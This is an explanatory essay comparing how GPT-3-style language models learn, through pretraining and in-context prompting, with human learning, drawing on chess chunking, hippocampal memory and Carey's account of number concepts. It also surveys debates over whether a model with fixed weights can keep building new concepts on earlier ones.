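# Language models as learners: how GPT-3-style systems compare with human lifelong learning

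## How GPT-3-style models and people each learn

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020, attracted attention because a few examples typed into it were often enough to get it to do a task it hadn't been specially trained for. People can do something similar. Most adults can carry on a word game after two or three examples. This similarity led researchers to compare the two, and they still argue about how much such a model has in common with a human learner. They also disagree about whether it could match human lifelong learning, in which people keep acquiring knowledge and skills that build on what they already have.

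Comparing a GPT-3-style model with a person requires a fairly exact picture of how each learns. The model is easier to describe because engineers built it and published its dimensions.

### Predicting the next token

GPT-3 works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its training consists of one exercise repeated on an enormous scale. Take the unfinished sentence "She put the ice cream in the freezer so that it would not". For every token in its vocabulary, the network computes a probability that this token comes next. Suppose (the figures are invented) that "melt" gets 0.5, "spoil" gets 0.1, and thousands of other tokens share the rest. The original text continues with "melt". The training program then scores the prediction by taking the negative logarithm of the probability that the correct token received. With base-2 logarithms, a probability of 0.5 costs 1 bit. If "melt" had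 received only 1/8, the cost would have been 3 bits. Over a text of N tokens the average cost, or loss, is

loss = −(1/N) × Σ log₂ p(token | all the tokens before it)

The probabilities depend on the network's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it. For each weight, the program calculates which direction of change would have lowered the loss, moves the weight slightly in that direction, and then repeats the process on more text. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the answers the model is trained to predict.

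Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) introduced GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. They trained a network of 175 billion weights on 300 billion tokens, adjusting the weights about once every 3.2 million tokens, or roughly 94,000 times in total. Most of the text came from a filtered crawl of the web, with books and Wikipedia mixed in. Training went over Wikipedia about 3.4 times but covered less than half of the web material, so most passages appeared once or not at all.

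*The Scaling Hypothesis*, a long essay written in response to GPT-3, outlines the order in which a network learns the features of text and gives the loss at each stage in bits per character. A network that has learned nothing has a loss of 8 bits. Learning the frequencies of letters and spaces lowers the loss to about 5 bits, and learning spelling and punctuation lowers it to 3 or 4. The network then learns which words tend to occur together, so that "Washington" becomes more likely near "Jefferson". At about 2 bits, its sentences start to make sense. People who guess the next character of an English text score around 0.7 bits.

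The sequence is an illustration, not a log of GPT-3's own training. A network that doesn't know which pronoun goes with the name Janelle might pick "he" or "she" at random. Any reader would notice the mistakes, yet getting the pronoun right every time would improve the average loss by less than 0.02 bits per character. Much of what people would call understanding changes the loss by that little or less, so the average loss is a poor guide to what a network has learned.

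### Inside a forward pass

GPT-3 is a transformer, a kind of network that moves information between the tokens of a text through a mechanism called attention. It first replaces each token with a list of 12,288 numbers. These lists then pass through 96 layers in sequence, and each layer changes them in two steps.

Attention is the step in which tokens exchange information. Every layer of GPT-3 has 96 attention units, known as heads. For each token, a head computes three short lists of 128 numbers, called the query, the key and the value. It then compares the query of the current token, q, with the key of each earlier token, k. The weight that an earlier token receives is proportional to

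exp(q · k / √128)

where q · k is the sum of the products of corresponding numbers. The head uses these weights to take an average of the values, and the result feeds into the current token's list. (In half of the layers the engineers restricted the comparison to a limited pattern of tokens, mainly to save computation.) In the freezer sentence, this is how information from "ice cream" can reach the end of the sentence, where the network has to produce "melt".

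The second step processes each token separately. It expands the token's list of numbers to four times its width, from 12,288 to 49,152, applies a simple non-linear function, and shrinks the list back. This step contains most of the network's weights. If d is the original width of 12,288, the attention step needs about 4d² weights per layer and the second step about 8d². Over 96 layers, the combined 12d² comes to 174 billion weights, nearly all of GPT-3.

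After the last layer, the model uses the last token's list of numbers to compute the probabilities for the next token. One run through the layers is called a forward pass. To produce a longer text, the software uses the probabilities to pick a token, adds it to the text and runs another pass. The model uses the same 96 layers to produce each new token, however easy or hard the question is.

The numbers the model computes while making a prediction are called activations. They depend on the input text, whereas the weights stay the same for every text. Each pass can only take into account a limited amount of text, called the context window. In GPT-3 this is 2,048 tokens, or perhaps 1,500 English words. Text before that window has no influence on the prediction.

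### What a prompt changes

Something like learning might happen at two stages in a GPT-3-style model. Training changes the weights and stops before anyone uses the model. The prompt, which is the text a user supplies, changes only the activations.

A translation task shows how much the second kind of change can do. Suppose the prompt is "Translate English to French: dog → chien, bread → pain, window →". The most likely continuation is "fenêtre", and a network that predicts text well will produce it. The instruction and the word pairs change the network's activations, and therefore its probabilities, while its weights stay fixed. Brown and colleagues call it in-context learning when instructions or examples in the prompt improve performance on a task in this way. They distinguish zero-shot learning, with only an instruction, from one-shot, with one example, and few-shot, for which they typically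 used 10 to 100 examples because that is how many fit in the context window. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) adopts the same three terms.

GPT-3 translated better when its prompt included examples. Its translations from French into English scored 21.2 with only an instruction, 33.7 with one example and 39.2 with 64. These are BLEU scores, which measure the overlap between a machine's translation and a human one on a scale from 0 to 100. The gains from English into French were smaller, from 25.2 to 28.3 and then 32.6. A page or two of sentence pairs is too little to teach a language, so GPT-3 must have learned French during pretraining, the long first stage of next-token prediction, in which about 7 per cent of the text, by word count, was in languages other than English.

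Sometimes the examples supply only the form of the answer. In LAMBADA, a test in which the model has to produce the last word of a passage, a network cannot tell that exactly one word is missing, so it also gives probability to longer continuations. Brown and colleagues rewrote the test as fill-in-the-blank sentences, starting with one about Alice visiting her friend, where the answer is "Bob". Several such examples raised GPT-3's accuracy from 76.2 to 86.4 per cent, though a single example lowered it to 72.5. The format that helped GPT-3, the largest model in their series, lowered the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20 points, so training has to produce the ability to benefit from examples, and small networks may lack it.

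Brown and colleagues describe two loops. In the outer loop, pretraining builds a broad set of skills into the weights. In the inner loop, the network applies those skills to the task in the prompt, within a single forward pass. They call this meta-learning, or learning to learn, and leave open whether the inner loop ever acquires a new task or only recognises one that the outer loop has already covered. *The Scaling Hypothesis* makes the bolder claim that attention acts as a set of "fast weights", a quick, temporary substitute for the slow changes that training makes. In both accounts the effect doesn't outlast the session, so a user who opens a new one gets the same 175 billion weights and has to supply the examples again.

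### What the models of 2026 add

Brown and colleagues did not expect pure text prediction to be enough. They suggested learning the goal of training from human judgements, adding reinforcement learning, and adding images to give the model some contact with the world that text describes. *The Scaling Hypothesis* asked in 2020 whether people would soon be discussing far larger networks trained on video and pictures as well as text, with reinforcement learning on thousands of tasks such as coding. The editor answered "Roughly, yes" in a note added in October 2025.

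Developers still train the leading models of late 2026 on next-token prediction first. They then train them further by rewarding outputs that succeed, such as a program that passes its tests, and adjusting the weights to make such outputs more likely. The models also take in images and write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Writing out reasoning grew out of prompting. *Dive into Deep Learning* reports that models answer mathematical and common-sense problems better when the prompt includes examples with intermediate steps, and that even adding "Let's think step by step" can help. Each written step goes into the context window, where later forward passes can use it. Developers have also connected the models to tools such as search engines, and to files of notes that the software saves and puts back into the window on a later day.

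When comparing learners, it matters whether these additions change the network's weights. Reinforcement learning does, but before release. Written reasoning, tools, notes and images in a prompt give the network more or better input while its weights stay fixed. GPT-3 is small and old by the standards of 2026, but the distinction between fixed weights and temporary activations is still the right place to start.

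### What people hold in mind, and what they keep

Human working memory, which holds whatever a person has in mind at the moment, has room for only a handful of items, far less than GPT-3's 2,048-token window. Chess gave psychologists a good way to study how people become experts despite this limit.

In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) showed a master, a strong amateur and a beginner positions of about 25 pieces from the middle of real games. Each player looked at a position for five seconds and then rebuilt it from memory. The master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When Chase and Simon arranged the pieces at random, the master's advantage vanished, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done with real positions. So the master's better memory was specific to chess rather than general.

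Chase and Simon explained the master's recall by chunking. A master sees a familiar group of pieces, such as a castled king behind its pawns, as one unit. Working memory has to hold only a label for the unit, which gives access to its contents in long-term memory. If working memory holds about five labels and a master can recall 20 pieces or more, each chunk must contain four or five pieces. The timing of the players' moves gave this some support. They put down several pieces in quick succession and then paused, and Chase and Simon treated a pause of more than about two seconds as the border between two chunks. In a further set of nine positions, the master recognised four but rebuilt those hardly better than the other five (83 per cent of the pieces against 79), so he was not simply remembering famous games.

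Chase and Simon's study had only three players, and later work has corrected some of its findings. Strong players keep a slight advantage on random boards, and masters seem to use fewer and larger chunks than Chase and Simon supposed, some with as many as 15 pieces. The main point still holds. Practice leaves working memory about the same size but adds to the long-term stock of units that a single label can recall, which lets people think thoughts that would not have fitted in working memory before.

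The brain appears to have two ways of getting that stock into long-term memory. Some of the evidence comes from a patient known as HM, after surgeons removed large parts of his hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, and some of the tissue around it. His intellect was intact and so, apparently, were his memories of the distant past, but he could barely form new memories of events. McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995) review his case and many others in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*. Patients with such damage have great trouble learning that "lamp" goes with "turnip", which a healthy adult can learn after hearing the pair once. They can still learn to trace a figure seen in a mirror, and they pick up the pattern shared by a set of items as well as anyone.

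Older memories survive the damage better than recent ones, and in severe cases the loss reaches back 15 years or more. Animal experiments indicate that this happens because memories change after learning, not simply because recent memories are more fragile. In two studies, rats that lost the hippocampus within a day of an experience later performed at chance, while rats operated on later did much better, even though more time had passed since the experience.

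McClelland and colleagues propose that the hippocampus stores an experience immediately and then repeatedly reinstates it in the neocortex, the folded outer part of the brain. Each reinstatement slightly changes the connections there, until the neocortex can support the memory without the hippocampus. They explain this arrangement by drawing on artificial neural networks, which discover the structure that many items share only if they learn each item gradually and interleave it with the others. Rapid changes to learn one new item would disrupt what the network already holds, a problem engineers also face when they update a language model. Having both a fast store and a slow one avoids this problem, so a person can remember today's news without damaging knowledge built up over years.

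GPT-3's weights changed slowly, over mixed material, as the theory says the neocortex does, and its activations respond at once, as the hippocampus does. But GPT-3 has no obvious counterpart to the exchange between the hippocampus and the neocortex, because no process carries anything from its activations back into its weights.

### How children arrive at numbers

People store facts and patterns, but they also acquire concepts that they previously had no means of expressing. Susan Carey, a psychologist at Harvard, regards this as the most important difference between human learning and that of other animals. In *Bootstrapping & the origin of concepts* (2004), she calls the process bootstrapping, after the impossible feat of pulling oneself up by one's own bootstraps, because learners end up with more expressive power than they started with.

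Carey's best-known example is counting, which she describes in *Précis of The Origin of Concepts* (2011). Shortly after their second birthday, American middle-class children can recite "one, two, three, four" while pointing at objects, but they don't know what counting is for. The list means about as much to them as "a, b, c, d". They first work out what "one" means and treat all the other number words as something like "some". They learn "two" seven to nine months later, then "three", then "four". *Bootstrapping in a Language of Thought*, which models this development, describes how researchers test children by asking them for a certain number of objects. A "two-knower" can hand over one or two but has not yet learned the larger numbers.

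Children learn "five" and "six" less laboriously than the first few number words. According to Carey, the child has already memorised the list of number words and learned what the first few mean, and notices that each step along the list goes with one more object in the set. The child then infers by induction that any number word on the list stands for a set with one more object than the word before it. This insight comes a year and a half to two years after the child first recites the list.

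In Carey's account, children need the empty list of number words to learn what numbers mean. She calls the list a placeholder structure, a set of symbols that the learner can relate to each other before they mean much. Infants can track up to three or four individual objects and have a rough sense of larger quantities, but neither ability lets them tell 10 from 11, as children can once they understand how counting works. Carey takes the consistency of children's results as evidence of a real change of system. A "two-knower", who understands only "one" and "two", on one task is also a two-knower on quite different tasks, and children who succeed with large numbers on one task succeed on all of them.

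Carey names Jerry Fodor and Steven Pinker among those who deny that such jumps in expressive power occur. Other psychologists think that evolution supplied the concept of number, or that children get it from the grammar of their language, with little help from counting. The dispute is about where the concept comes from, not whether two-year-olds lack a command of exact number that they have a few years later.

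The later stages of learning about number are the most relevant to the comparison with machines. Once "number" means whole number, the child can learn to add, to subtract, and to multiply by adding repeatedly. Fractions require a further change in the concept, because there is no longer a next number after 1, and there are infinitely many numbers between any two. Many people never fully make this change. Carey reports that half of the college-bound students who take the SAT, the American university entrance test, do not understand fractions and decimals. Those who do understand them can use the new concept elsewhere. For example, younger children tend to say that a single grain of rice weighs nothing. When a teacher points out that 50 grains weigh something, a child who understands that a quantity can be divided without end can resolve the contradiction. Carey finds that children's progress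 with fractions is closely linked to their progress with the concepts of matter and weight. Both build on the concept of number that the child earlier formed from a meaningless list.

### The questions at issue

The question of whether GPT-3 learns "like a person" can be divided into narrower questions that evidence can address. One is which human learning process a model resembles. People have several, and training, prompting and the stored notes of recent systems may not all match the same one. Another is how much can be learned from text alone. The children in Carey's account had objects to count as well as words to recite, while GPT-3 had only the words.

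The third question is whether such systems are capable of cumulative concept learning, the kind of growth that leads from the count list to fractions and on to weight. The term needs a definition that a machine could fail to meet. The definition used here has several conditions, all of which the number example meets. The concept must be new to the learner, neither already present nor available under another name. Translation into French does not qualify, because GPT-3 learned French in pretraining. The learner must also retain the concept, so one that is explained in a prompt and gone by the next session does not qualify, however well the model handles it in the meantime. The learner must then reuse the concept as part of later concepts that are also new, as a child does when building fractions on whole numbers.

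The last condition is that the chain can keep getting longer, with no apparent limit set by the learner's design. No finite series of tests can prove that there is no limit, so the condition requires only that none appears. People should be held to the same condition. Many stop at fractions, and those who go further rely on help. Children take their placeholder symbols from adults, and in Carey's historical cases, Kepler, Darwin and Maxwell each needed years to construct a new theory with the aid of mathematics, diagrams and borrowed analogies. A fair test allows a machine comparable help from teachers, books and notes, and checks whether its concepts keep building on each other.

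## Which part of human learning does training a model resemble?

GPT-3 was trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet the trained model could pick up the form of a task from a few lines in its prompt. Whether it is a slow or quick learner depends on which stage of the model one compares with which human process. Some researchers compare training with evolution and the prompt with a human life. Others compare training with growing up and the prompt with working memory. A few think training is unlike anything in an animal's history.

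### Training as evolution

In *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, the AI researcher Jacob Buckman starts from the differences between networks and people. (Gradient descent is the method training uses to adjust a network's weights.) A network is trained first and then used, while people have no such division. Pretraining takes several orders of magnitude more text than a person of similar fluency ever encounters. People can learn a skill from an explanation, but fine-tuning a network on a new skill takes a large dataset. Fine-tuning can also ruin a skill the network already had, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

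Buckman compares pretraining to evolution, and thinks these differences look strange only because people have been comparing the wrong things. Evolution slowly compressed the experience of countless ancestors into DNA, using enormous resources, and each person then learns quickly within one lifetime. Similarly, pretraining slowly compresses human writing into weights, and the prompt then gives the model new skills within seconds. The mathematics is similar too, since under certain assumptions a trait changes from one generation to the next in the direction that raises fitness fastest, just as training moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest.

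*A learned agent is not the same as a learning agent*, an essay from the early days of ChatGPT, draws the same comparison in more detail, likening the weights to DNA and the conversation so far to everything a person has learned since birth. On this view, ChatGPT doesn't know that Lincoln was a president in the way people know it. Its knowledge is more like a child's reflex to pull a hand away from a hot oven, and only what the user tells it about Lincoln counts as learned. The author later withdrew most of the essay, partly because it had left out how much children learn from sources other than language.

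Brown and colleagues describe an outer loop, in which the model is trained, and an inner loop, in which it learns from a prompt. These two levels resemble evolution and learning within a lifetime. If the comparison holds, the amount of text a model needs should not count against it, since evolution took far more than one lifetime. The fair measure of its learning would be how much it gains from a prompt.

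### Training as a lifetime

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Steven Byrnes (2021) instead compares the genome with the code that engineers write to set up and train a network. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a machine with roughly the range of human abilities.) In his comparison, the engineers take the place of evolution, training corresponds to learning within a lifetime, and the trained network corresponds to an adult.

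Byrnes thinks people are unlikely to build AGI by running an automated search that finds an intelligent learner whose workings nobody designed, though those who invoke evolution often expect this. In his view, automated search suits very complicated programs that take little compute to run, such as one that recognises trucks in photographs. Learning algorithms take a lot of compute to run but rest on a few simple principles, so people can design them, and he points out that people designed all the well-known ones.

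GPT-3 complicates this argument because nobody programmed in-context learning into it, so an automated search produced a learner of some kind. Byrnes acknowledges this in an added note but doubts that such learning is enough for AGI, because he thinks building new ideas on top of other new ideas requires the learning algorithm to keep running.

Quintin Pope has a different objection to the evolution analogy. When an animal dies, everything it learned is lost, and only its genes are passed on. In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, Pope supposes that a brain makes what he considers a conservative two updates a second, or about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation. All of these updates are then lost, and the balance of genes shifts only slightly. Humans escaped some of this waste by passing on knowledge through culture, which is how Pope explains the sudden growth of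 human abilities.

AI developers don't train models the way evolution shaped humans. GPT-3's roughly 94,000 updates all changed the same network, and each built on the earlier ones. One could still compare training to evolution by treating each stretch of text as a tiny lifetime, since whatever the activations pick up from it is lost afterwards. But for GPT-3 such a lifetime would last at most 2,048 tokens, while Pope counts 1.2 billion updates in a human one. He concludes that training is more like learning within a lifetime than like evolution.

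Byrnes and Pope discuss training. Andrej Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI in its early years, makes a similar comparison for the prompt. In the October 2025 podcast interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he told Dwarkesh Patel that knowledge in the weights is like a hazy recollection of something read a year ago, while the contents of the context window are in the model's working memory. A model's answer to a question about a book will often be roughly right, but it will be much better if the user pastes in the chapter.

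Patel offered some figures that help explain why. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens. The version with 70 billion weights can store about 0.07 bits per token of that text. For each token in its context window, it stores about 320 kilobytes of keys and values for attention, some 35 million times as much. These figures measure storage, much of which may be redundant, but the gap is so large that a difference in accuracy is no surprise.

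### Ghosts and squirrels

Karpathy (2025) finds the comparison with memory useful, but he doesn't think a model is a kind of person. In *Animals vs Ghosts*, he points to the zebra, which can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes of birth. It could not have learned this from scratch by twitching its muscles at random, so evolution must have given it a brain already mostly prepared to run. Developers can't rerun evolution, so they start by training their networks to imitate documents from the internet.

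Karpathy calls pretraining "our crappy evolution" because it gives a model a head start, but he expects imitation to produce a different kind of mind from an animal's. He describes developers as summoning ghosts, imperfect replicas made from what people have written, rather than building animals. Further training might make the ghosts more like animals, or the two might stay as different as planes and birds. He also uses memory as an analogy for where a model's information is stored.

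He was responding to an interview with Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program tries actions and learns from the rewards. In that interview, *Richard Sutton* (September 2025), Sutton told Patel that language models learn what a person would say in a given situation, whereas animals learn what will happen if they do something. Sutton thinks anyone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence, with language as a thin layer on top.

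Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, takes a position in between. In February 2026 he told Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that pretraining falls somewhere between evolution and human learning, and in-context learning between people's long-term and short-term learning. He noted that a network starts with random weights, whereas a baby's brain starts with regions already connected to particular inputs and outputs. So pretraining has to supply some of the structure that evolution gave the baby. This view is plausible but hard to test, because Amodei doesn't say where in each range the process falls.

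### What a genome can hold

One way to choose between the analogies is to compare how much information each process passes on. Human DNA has about 3 billion bases, each carrying two bits because there are four kinds. That makes 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. *AI Learning Efficiency*, an essay on Wellesley College's computer science site, gives about 700 megabytes. GPT-3's 175 billion weights, at two bytes each, take up 350 gigabytes, roughly 500 times as much. The genome also encodes the whole body, not just the brain.

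In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), Patel puts the number of synapses in the human brain at 100 trillion. Synapses are the connections between brain cells, and their strengths are the nearest thing people have to weights. Even if the whole genome did nothing but set those strengths, it would have only about one bit for every 17,000 synapses, so it cannot list them the way GPT-3's file lists its weights. Most of the strengths must come from growth and experience. Patel thinks that evolution produced good rules and goals for learning, and that the strengths are adjusted during each lifetime.

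Size alone doesn't settle the question, because a short set of instructions can produce a large structure. When a reader raised this objection to *A learned agent*, its author replied that a few lines of code can compile to a lot of machine code, and that many synapses may be redundant. A reader of Buckman's essay argued that networks are also larger than necessary, with a smaller core inside. Both may be right, and the zebra's first run shows how much a compact genome can produce.

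These replies can't explain away the difference between what weights and genomes contain. GPT-3's weights contain French words, the plots of novels and the names of presidents, all available from the first prompt, and no genome contains anything of the sort. *AI Learning Efficiency* points out that genes don't vary with the language people speak. A baby born to French parents and brought up in Japan will grow up speaking Japanese. Buckman gives up the literal version of the analogy when he concedes that a model at the start of a session is far more advanced than a newborn, and that developers may be packing more into the weights than biology packs into DNA.

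A looser version of the evolution analogy still holds, in which a slow process produces a fast learner. When Patel objected that evolution supplies a way of finding knowledge and not the knowledge itself, Karpathy answered that pretraining stores facts and, separately, builds the circuits that let a network learn from a prompt and solve problems. The analogy fits only the circuits. Karpathy would like to remove much of the stored knowledge and keep what he calls the "cognitive core". If someone did this and the core still learned well from prompts, Buckman would have a much stronger case.

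Patel has another argument against using evolution to excuse how much data models need. If trillions of tokens of pretraining only made up for what evolution gave people, a pretrained model should need little teaching to learn a new skill, just as an educated adult doesn't need 100 professors to learn another programming language. Yet by Patel's account, AI companies hire hundreds of experts per skill to write examples and mark answers.

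Buckman could reply that this is still training, and so still corresponds to evolution, and that only the prompt should count. Amodei also told Patel that Anthropic designs its training tasks to produce general ability, much as it uses varied text in pretraining, and doesn't try to cover every skill. Patel relies largely on job advertisements and the revenue of the firms that supply the data. These show what companies pay for, which may be more than a model needs, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that pretraining leaves a model able to learn as an adult does.

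### Rewards, actions and surprises

The processes also differ in what they improve. Evolution favours whatever leaves more descendants, and an animal's success or failure is weak evidence of which of its genes were responsible. Pretraining scores a network's prediction of every token. According to Pope, a brain learns from rewards and from errors in predicting what it will sense. Pretraining closely resembles learning from prediction errors, but it has nothing like the rewards. Developers now add rewards in a later stage of training, but they choose the tasks and decide what counts as success, whereas a child's hunger arises on its own.

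Sutton's main complaint is that a model in pretraining doesn't act. Its predictions don't change the next word of the text, so in his view predicting that word isn't a real goal. Infants, by contrast, wave their hands and see what happens. Patel objected that children also copy their parents and go to school. He cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody could work out alone how to hunt seals in the Arctic, prepare the bait and process the meat safely, so each generation has to imitate its elders. Sutton agreed with Henrich but considered imitation a small addition to trial and error.

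They were partly using "imitation" in different senses. A child who copies a sound hears the result but has to discover which mouth movements produce it. Training a network on text is more direct, because the program compares the network's output with the correct one and adjusts the weights to match. The nearest human equivalent Karpathy can think of is holding a child's hand to show how to use a spoon, and he doubts that the brain learns from this in the same way. In a 2026 discussion, Byrnes likewise listed brains' lack of "true" imitative learning as one way they differ from language models.

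Still, Sutton's comparison with squirrels leaves out what matters most for cumulative concept learning. In Carey's account, children learn from adults to recite the list of number words long before they understand it, and later build arithmetic on it, which no squirrel does. If imitation is a thin layer on top of animal learning, that layer contains much of what separates people from squirrels and much of what GPT-3 learned from.

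Sutton and Patel also disagreed about whether a model can be surprised. Sutton said that nothing unexpected ever makes it change. Patel answered that in next-token prediction, the model guesses what comes next and updates on the error. Patel's description fits training, in which the next token comes from the text and a bad guess changes the weights. When the model is in use, it generates the next token itself, and a user's unexpected reply changes its activations but not its weights, which fits Sutton's description.

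Sutton counts prediction among the basic ways animals learn, and pretraining is learning by prediction, so the disagreement is smaller than it sounded. But the network learns to predict what people wrote about the world, and he thinks this is no substitute for predicting the world itself.

### When learning stops

People never leave training, because each person's brain keeps learning in whatever surroundings it finds. Pope makes this point against those who describe our ancestors as the training stage and modern life as the test. Sutton says in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* that all learning is continual and that a language model's weights "never change" while it is in use.

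The lifetime analogy fits worst once the model is released. If training corresponds to growing up, a released model is like an adult who can remember the past and follow a conversation but can't form new long-term memories. HM, the patient who lost most of his hippocampus, was in a similar position. Byrnes makes the same comparison, writing that a person's stock of ideas would be "like an amnesiac" if it were cut off from the process that keeps revising it.

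The evolution analogy does better on this test, since people learn even though their genes also stay fixed. However, what people learn lasts for decades, while GPT-3 loses everything it picked up from a prompt when the session ends. Saved notes recover part of this, and Karpathy mentions them as a way for models to learn during use by storing information as text instead of in their weights.

Longer context windows complicate the comparison further. Patel estimates that people hear and read about 2,000 words an hour. At that rate, GPT-3's window holds about 45 minutes of language, while a window of a million tokens, the length that Amodei mentioned, holds a little over three weeks of waking life. Because that is far longer than working memory lasts but far shorter than a lifetime, Amodei's placement of in-context learning between short-term and long-term learning looks reasonable for such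 a model, at least by length. The length of the window doesn't show how well the model uses the text in it.

### Learning French

Whether GPT-3 learned French efficiently depends heavily on which part of human learning we compare training to. GPT-3 learned the language in pretraining, from text that probably ran to billions of words. *AI Learning Efficiency* gives 105 million words as a deliberately high estimate of what a child could hear by the age of four. If training is like childhood, GPT-3 was a very slow learner, since it probably used many times more words than a French child hears before starting school.

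If training corresponds to evolution, GPT-3's knowledge of French was innate and its learning began with the prompt. Putting 64 pairs of sentences in the prompt nearly doubled its score for translating French into English, compared with giving it an instruction alone. This learning looks extraordinarily fast only because the analogy treats a whole language as inherited, which it never is for a human child. Anyone who takes the analogy seriously should teach the model, entirely in the prompt, a language that was missing from its training text.

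An English-speaking adult who takes up French is a different case, because they already know a related language and have years of knowledge about the world. It would be unfair to count only their hours in the classroom. Byrnes accepts the same point about teenagers, who learn to drive in about 30 hours while self-driving cars need vast amounts of data. But he also says that no known general-purpose algorithm could spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then learn to drive a real car in 30 hours. A similar experiment for French would take a network with an adult's experience but no French, and count the lessons it needed.

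Sutton would consider the speed of learning irrelevant. A toddler who says "pain", French for "bread", may get a piece of bread and so find out whether the word worked. GPT-3 learned which words tend to follow "pain" in French documents, and its training did not depend on what happened when it used the word.

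## The argument that a fixed network cannot keep building concepts on concepts

GPT-3 can store what a user teaches it only in its activations. Byrnes thinks this prevents it from doing the most important part of human learning. He argues that a network with fixed weights can combine the concepts it already has, often impressively, but can't keep building new concepts out of other new ones. He set out versions of this argument in 2020, 2021 and 2026. The latest depends mainly on how many steps a network can take in sequence.

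### Bedrock and tower

Byrnes published *Can you get AGI from a Transformer?* in 2020, soon after GPT-3 appeared. He had so little confidence in it that he almost deleted it, and in 2023 he warned readers in an added notice not to assume he still agreed with most of it. But two of its ideas reappear in his later work.

Byrnes used quantum capacitance, a concept from physics, to illustrate how people learn from an explanation. A reader who finds it confusing compares a couple of descriptions, relates them to familiar ideas, and rejects any interpretation that contradicts the physics they already know. Once they find one that works, they can use the concept and build on it. Byrnes expected a larger GPT model to learn the concept from training text that used it many times, but doubted that one good explanation would be enough. He agreed that a prompt could change the model's activations quickly,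 but thought this would take it no more than "a couple steps of inferential distance" from concepts that people often used in the training text.

The other idea is that GPT-3 can't extend a search the way a person can. Someone who can't find a camouflaged animal in a photograph can keep looking, and may suddenly see it after a minute. GPT-3 always has 96 layers. Byrnes argued that if a transformer's layers imitate the first 100 milliseconds or so of a brain's search, the model can never get any further.

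In a 2021 discussion under his essay on the evolution analogy, he described the hard part of learning as laying a "solid bedrock of knowledge and ideas" and then building new ideas on old ones "in an arbitrarily high tower". Training builds such a tower in the weights, but he didn't think activations could do the same.

In Byrnes's example, a person who sees a banana hat for the first time knows at once how to pick it up and roughly what it weighs, by combining what they know about bananas with what they know about hats. Byrnes thinks GPT-3's activations do something similar, with a larger working memory than a person's. But he thinks nobody can learn linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices, without changing their synapses, because it has so many new concepts that build on each other.

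Byrnes's reason is more about organisation than capacity. A bicycle mechanic learns thousands of connected facts, such as what a loose chain looks like and how it feels to the rider. Byrnes pictures each fact as a small routine that runs only in the right situation. A programmer can safely believe that Python code runs the same on Windows and Mac because other routines handle the exceptions, such as file paths. Facts in working memory or a notebook lack these connections, so the more of them a person adds, the more that person overlooks. Chase and Simon's chess master could remember so many pieces only because he had already stored the familiar groups in long-term memory through practice.

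### Memory outside the weights

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that hardly anyone meets Byrnes's standard. Mathematicians might build concepts on concepts in this way, though he doubted even that, and people without paper certainly don't, yet we still call them intelligent. He also saw no reason why an AI system should need to change its weights to learn linear algebra. It could write what it learned into an external memory and read it back. Or it could be a recurrent network, which carries a set of numbers forward from each step to the next. A large enough set could serve the same function as synapses.

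Shah thought Byrnes was looking at the wrong level. To him, saying that people learn by editing synapses is like saying that a program works by changing values in a computer's memory, which is true but misses how people learn once they have courses and practice exercises. His point about people is fair, but it doesn't show that notes can replace changes inside the learner, because people who use notes are also changing their synapses.

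Another participant agreed with Byrnes, arguing that two parallel stores of knowledge would be odd. If a system learned English in training and French after release, the two skills would work in completely different ways. If it later read a correction to a fact from training, the old version would still be in the weights. Byrnes had raised the same problem, calling such a mixture "centaur-like" and asking how activations could override a mistaken belief stored in the weights.

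Shah found this arrangement quite plausible. Adults seem to learn languages differently from children, and on one theory, sleep moves the day's experiences into the synapses. The theory of McClelland and colleagues also gives the brain two stores, so having two can't be an objection in itself. But GPT-3 lacks a way to move knowledge from one store to the other.

Shah expected developers to add new knowledge by retraining their systems every few days or more. He thought constantly editing the weights might well prove more efficient, but he would have been surprised by a difference of many orders of magnitude. Byrnes objected to the word "efficient" because he thought a system that couldn't add to its own organised knowledge would be unable to do some things, no matter how many resources it had.

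Much research has since followed Shah's route. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) reports that the field largely treats continual learning as managing what is in the context window. Byrnes thinks the real difficulty is building new knowledge, not keeping track of information. He writes that no system of notes could turn a 15-year-old into a world expert without the 20 years of learning in between.

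### The linear-algebra test

In March 2026 Byrnes made a narrower claim, that a network can't learn how to keep learning by imitating a learner. In his example, a program learns the Atari game Breakout by trial and error, changing its weights over a million rounds. A transformer is trained to predict the program's moves over that whole history, and then its weights are frozen. Byrnes expects the transformer to play much like the program but not to keep improving as the program would. To keep improving, it would have to reproduce with activations alone what the program does by changing its weights millions of times. An ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could do this, because it would consider every possible program, including the learner itself, but a transformer is limited to the computations its architecture can perform.

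Researchers could test this by ending the recorded history before the program reaches its best play, then checking whether the transformer overtakes it. Byrnes complains that the papers he has read on this kind of imitation don't report such a test. A reader who thought one of them showed a transformer outperforming the program it imitated later agreed that he had misread the graph.

Byrnes proposed training a language model from scratch on text from which linear algebra, and everything derived from it, had been removed. The experimenters would put one or more linear algebra textbooks into the model's context window, then ask difficult questions that the books don't answer to see whether it could develop the subject further. He predicted that the model would fail. Nobody had run this experiment, although researchers have trained models that lack knowledge of narrower subjects.

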